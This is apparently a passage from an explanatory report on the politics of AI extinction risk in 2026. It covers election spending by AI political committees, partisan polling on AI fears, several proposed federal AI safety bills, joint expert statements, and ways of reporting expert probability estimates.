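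Coxon's resignation in September made the language harsher. Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", and Sacks has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). On 14 September Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fear of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). Two days later Hallas reported Sacks's suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

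Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. He concedes that many well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Both claims may be partly true, since rich donors pay for messages on each side, but voters can't learn from either how dangerous AI is.

"Accelerationist" seems to be less useful as a political insult. Journalists use it, and Basu writes that Trump has been one "from the start", but candidates who attack the industry use more vivid words. Annie Andrews won a Senate race in South Carolina against an opponent she called "Data Center Darline".

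### What the election money bought

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) reports that political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the November 2026 elections. A tracker run by Transformer divides them into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" groups, but Gage thinks those names hide the real factions. The pro-safety side includes populists who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology, so someone could support them without having any opinion about extinction.

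| Network | Main backers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Populist committees | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

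*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives that night, so a group that opposed mostly Republicans would have looked successful without spending anything. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the advocacy group announced an effort in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, but most of the Republicans its network backed lost.

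*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the anger at AI to data centers, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The election was therefore not a vote on P(doom). Spending by AI political groups also did not always follow party lines. In one Florida district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while the safety-minded Public First network backed his Republican opponent.

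### Whether the parties have moved apart

Concern that AI could end humanity has started to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives by September 2026. The gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives barely changed, which is some evidence that conservative leaders did not talk their supporters out of the fear.

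YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide by party in a poll from the week after Trump's posts. In that poll, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. The question covered AI's risks in general, so it can't show how much of the difference is about extinction.

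Political division over AI started from a low base. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which used surveys from 2024 and 2025, found that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than climate science but were less politically divided over it. Party loyalty also doesn't yet determine what policies people want. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies, a level that requires support from many Republicans. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in September on a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI.

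Basu reports that staff at AI companies fear warnings about AI catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. Climate change is a precedent, and Trump himself made the comparison.

### Do the labels predict who supports which bill?

If the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" described real political camps, we would expect doomers to support a law on catastrophic AI risk and accelerationists to oppose it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

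| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Could limit how fast AI's capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Requires approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

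Four of the five sponsors are Democrats, but Republicans had been more prominent a few months earlier. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, which he said would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on another AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

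Labels such as "pro-AI" do not reliably predict who will support a bill to regulate AI. The Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage describes as a pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future, praised the bipartisan version of the FRONTIER Act as "a serious step forward" in a statement on Capitol Releases. The Great American AI Act had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft of that act the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

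Whether a person thinks federal law should replace state law seems a better guide to their position on these bills than their label. The July FRONTIER Act promised uniform national standards, which AI companies generally want. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws, so the Alliance for a Better Future may like them less.

The White House's policy is the most surprising, because Trump is an accelerationist who has called AI takeover a hoax. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize what his administration already does. A White House task force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. There are still only a few proposals, and none has come to a vote, so opposition may follow the labels more closely once legislators have to commit themselves.

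### What the dispute does to research

Evidence that researchers change their behavior to avoid a label is mostly anecdotal. A few, including Dietterich, have declined surveys on AI risk because of their opinions. People who speak publicly also face attacks on their motives. These attacks may discourage their colleagues from speaking, but nobody knows how many have stayed silent.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In March 2025, WIRED reported that the American institute's new instructions to research partners no longer listed "AI safety" among the skills it wanted. A scientist who needs government support would have good reason to describe the same experiment as security work. But the governments also wanted different priorities, so the old research did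 not necessarily continue under the new names.

Researchers who disagree about the size of the risk have also signed the same public statements. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both sign, though LeCun did not. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Its signatories, who included both Bengio and Steve Bannon, were more politically varied than those of the first statement, but they were all already worried about superintelligence.

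In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the team behind *AI 2027*, who were on the other side of the debate. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that governments need to understand the industry better. They also agreed that an AI able to do everything humans can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed mainly about whether such an AI will arrive soon.

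The largest joint effort is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

The first edition gives no P(doom). It says experts agreed at the time that existing AI lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This wording lets people with very different estimates endorse the same text, but readers can't tell from "some" how common each opinion is.

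### Which remedies have worked

Agreeing on definitions is the easiest remedy, and it would prevent some false comparisons. It would probably not narrow the range of estimates much, since researchers who answered identically worded questions still disagreed widely.

Eight weeks of structured debate left skeptics and concerned experts almost as far apart as before, though the organizers learned that much of the disagreement was about timing. The *Asterisk* essay suggests that opponents can agree on policies without agreeing on a probability. Agreement on policies may be the more useful goal, but nobody has measured whether such an essay changes readers' minds.

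Many people also propose that journalists report a range of estimates, with reasons, instead of a single number. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal warnings of uncertainty lowered it more. Their participants read about quantities such as unemployment, where the range shows how precise a measurement is. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent is roughly similar, because it describes one person's uncertainty. But a range from 0.01 to 99.99 percent shows disagreement between people, and Gustafson and Rice's review suggests that audiences respond worse to that.

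In Koehler's experiment, the participants who saw only how many experts took each side judged the experts' agreement most accurately. This suggests reporting P(doom) with a chart of how many researchers gave each estimate, which would show both the cluster of low answers and the long tail of high ones. Readers also need the researchers' reasons, but presenting one quotation from each side misled Koehler's participants. A longer account might work better, and a newspaper could test that by showing some readers the chart alone and others the chart with the arguments.
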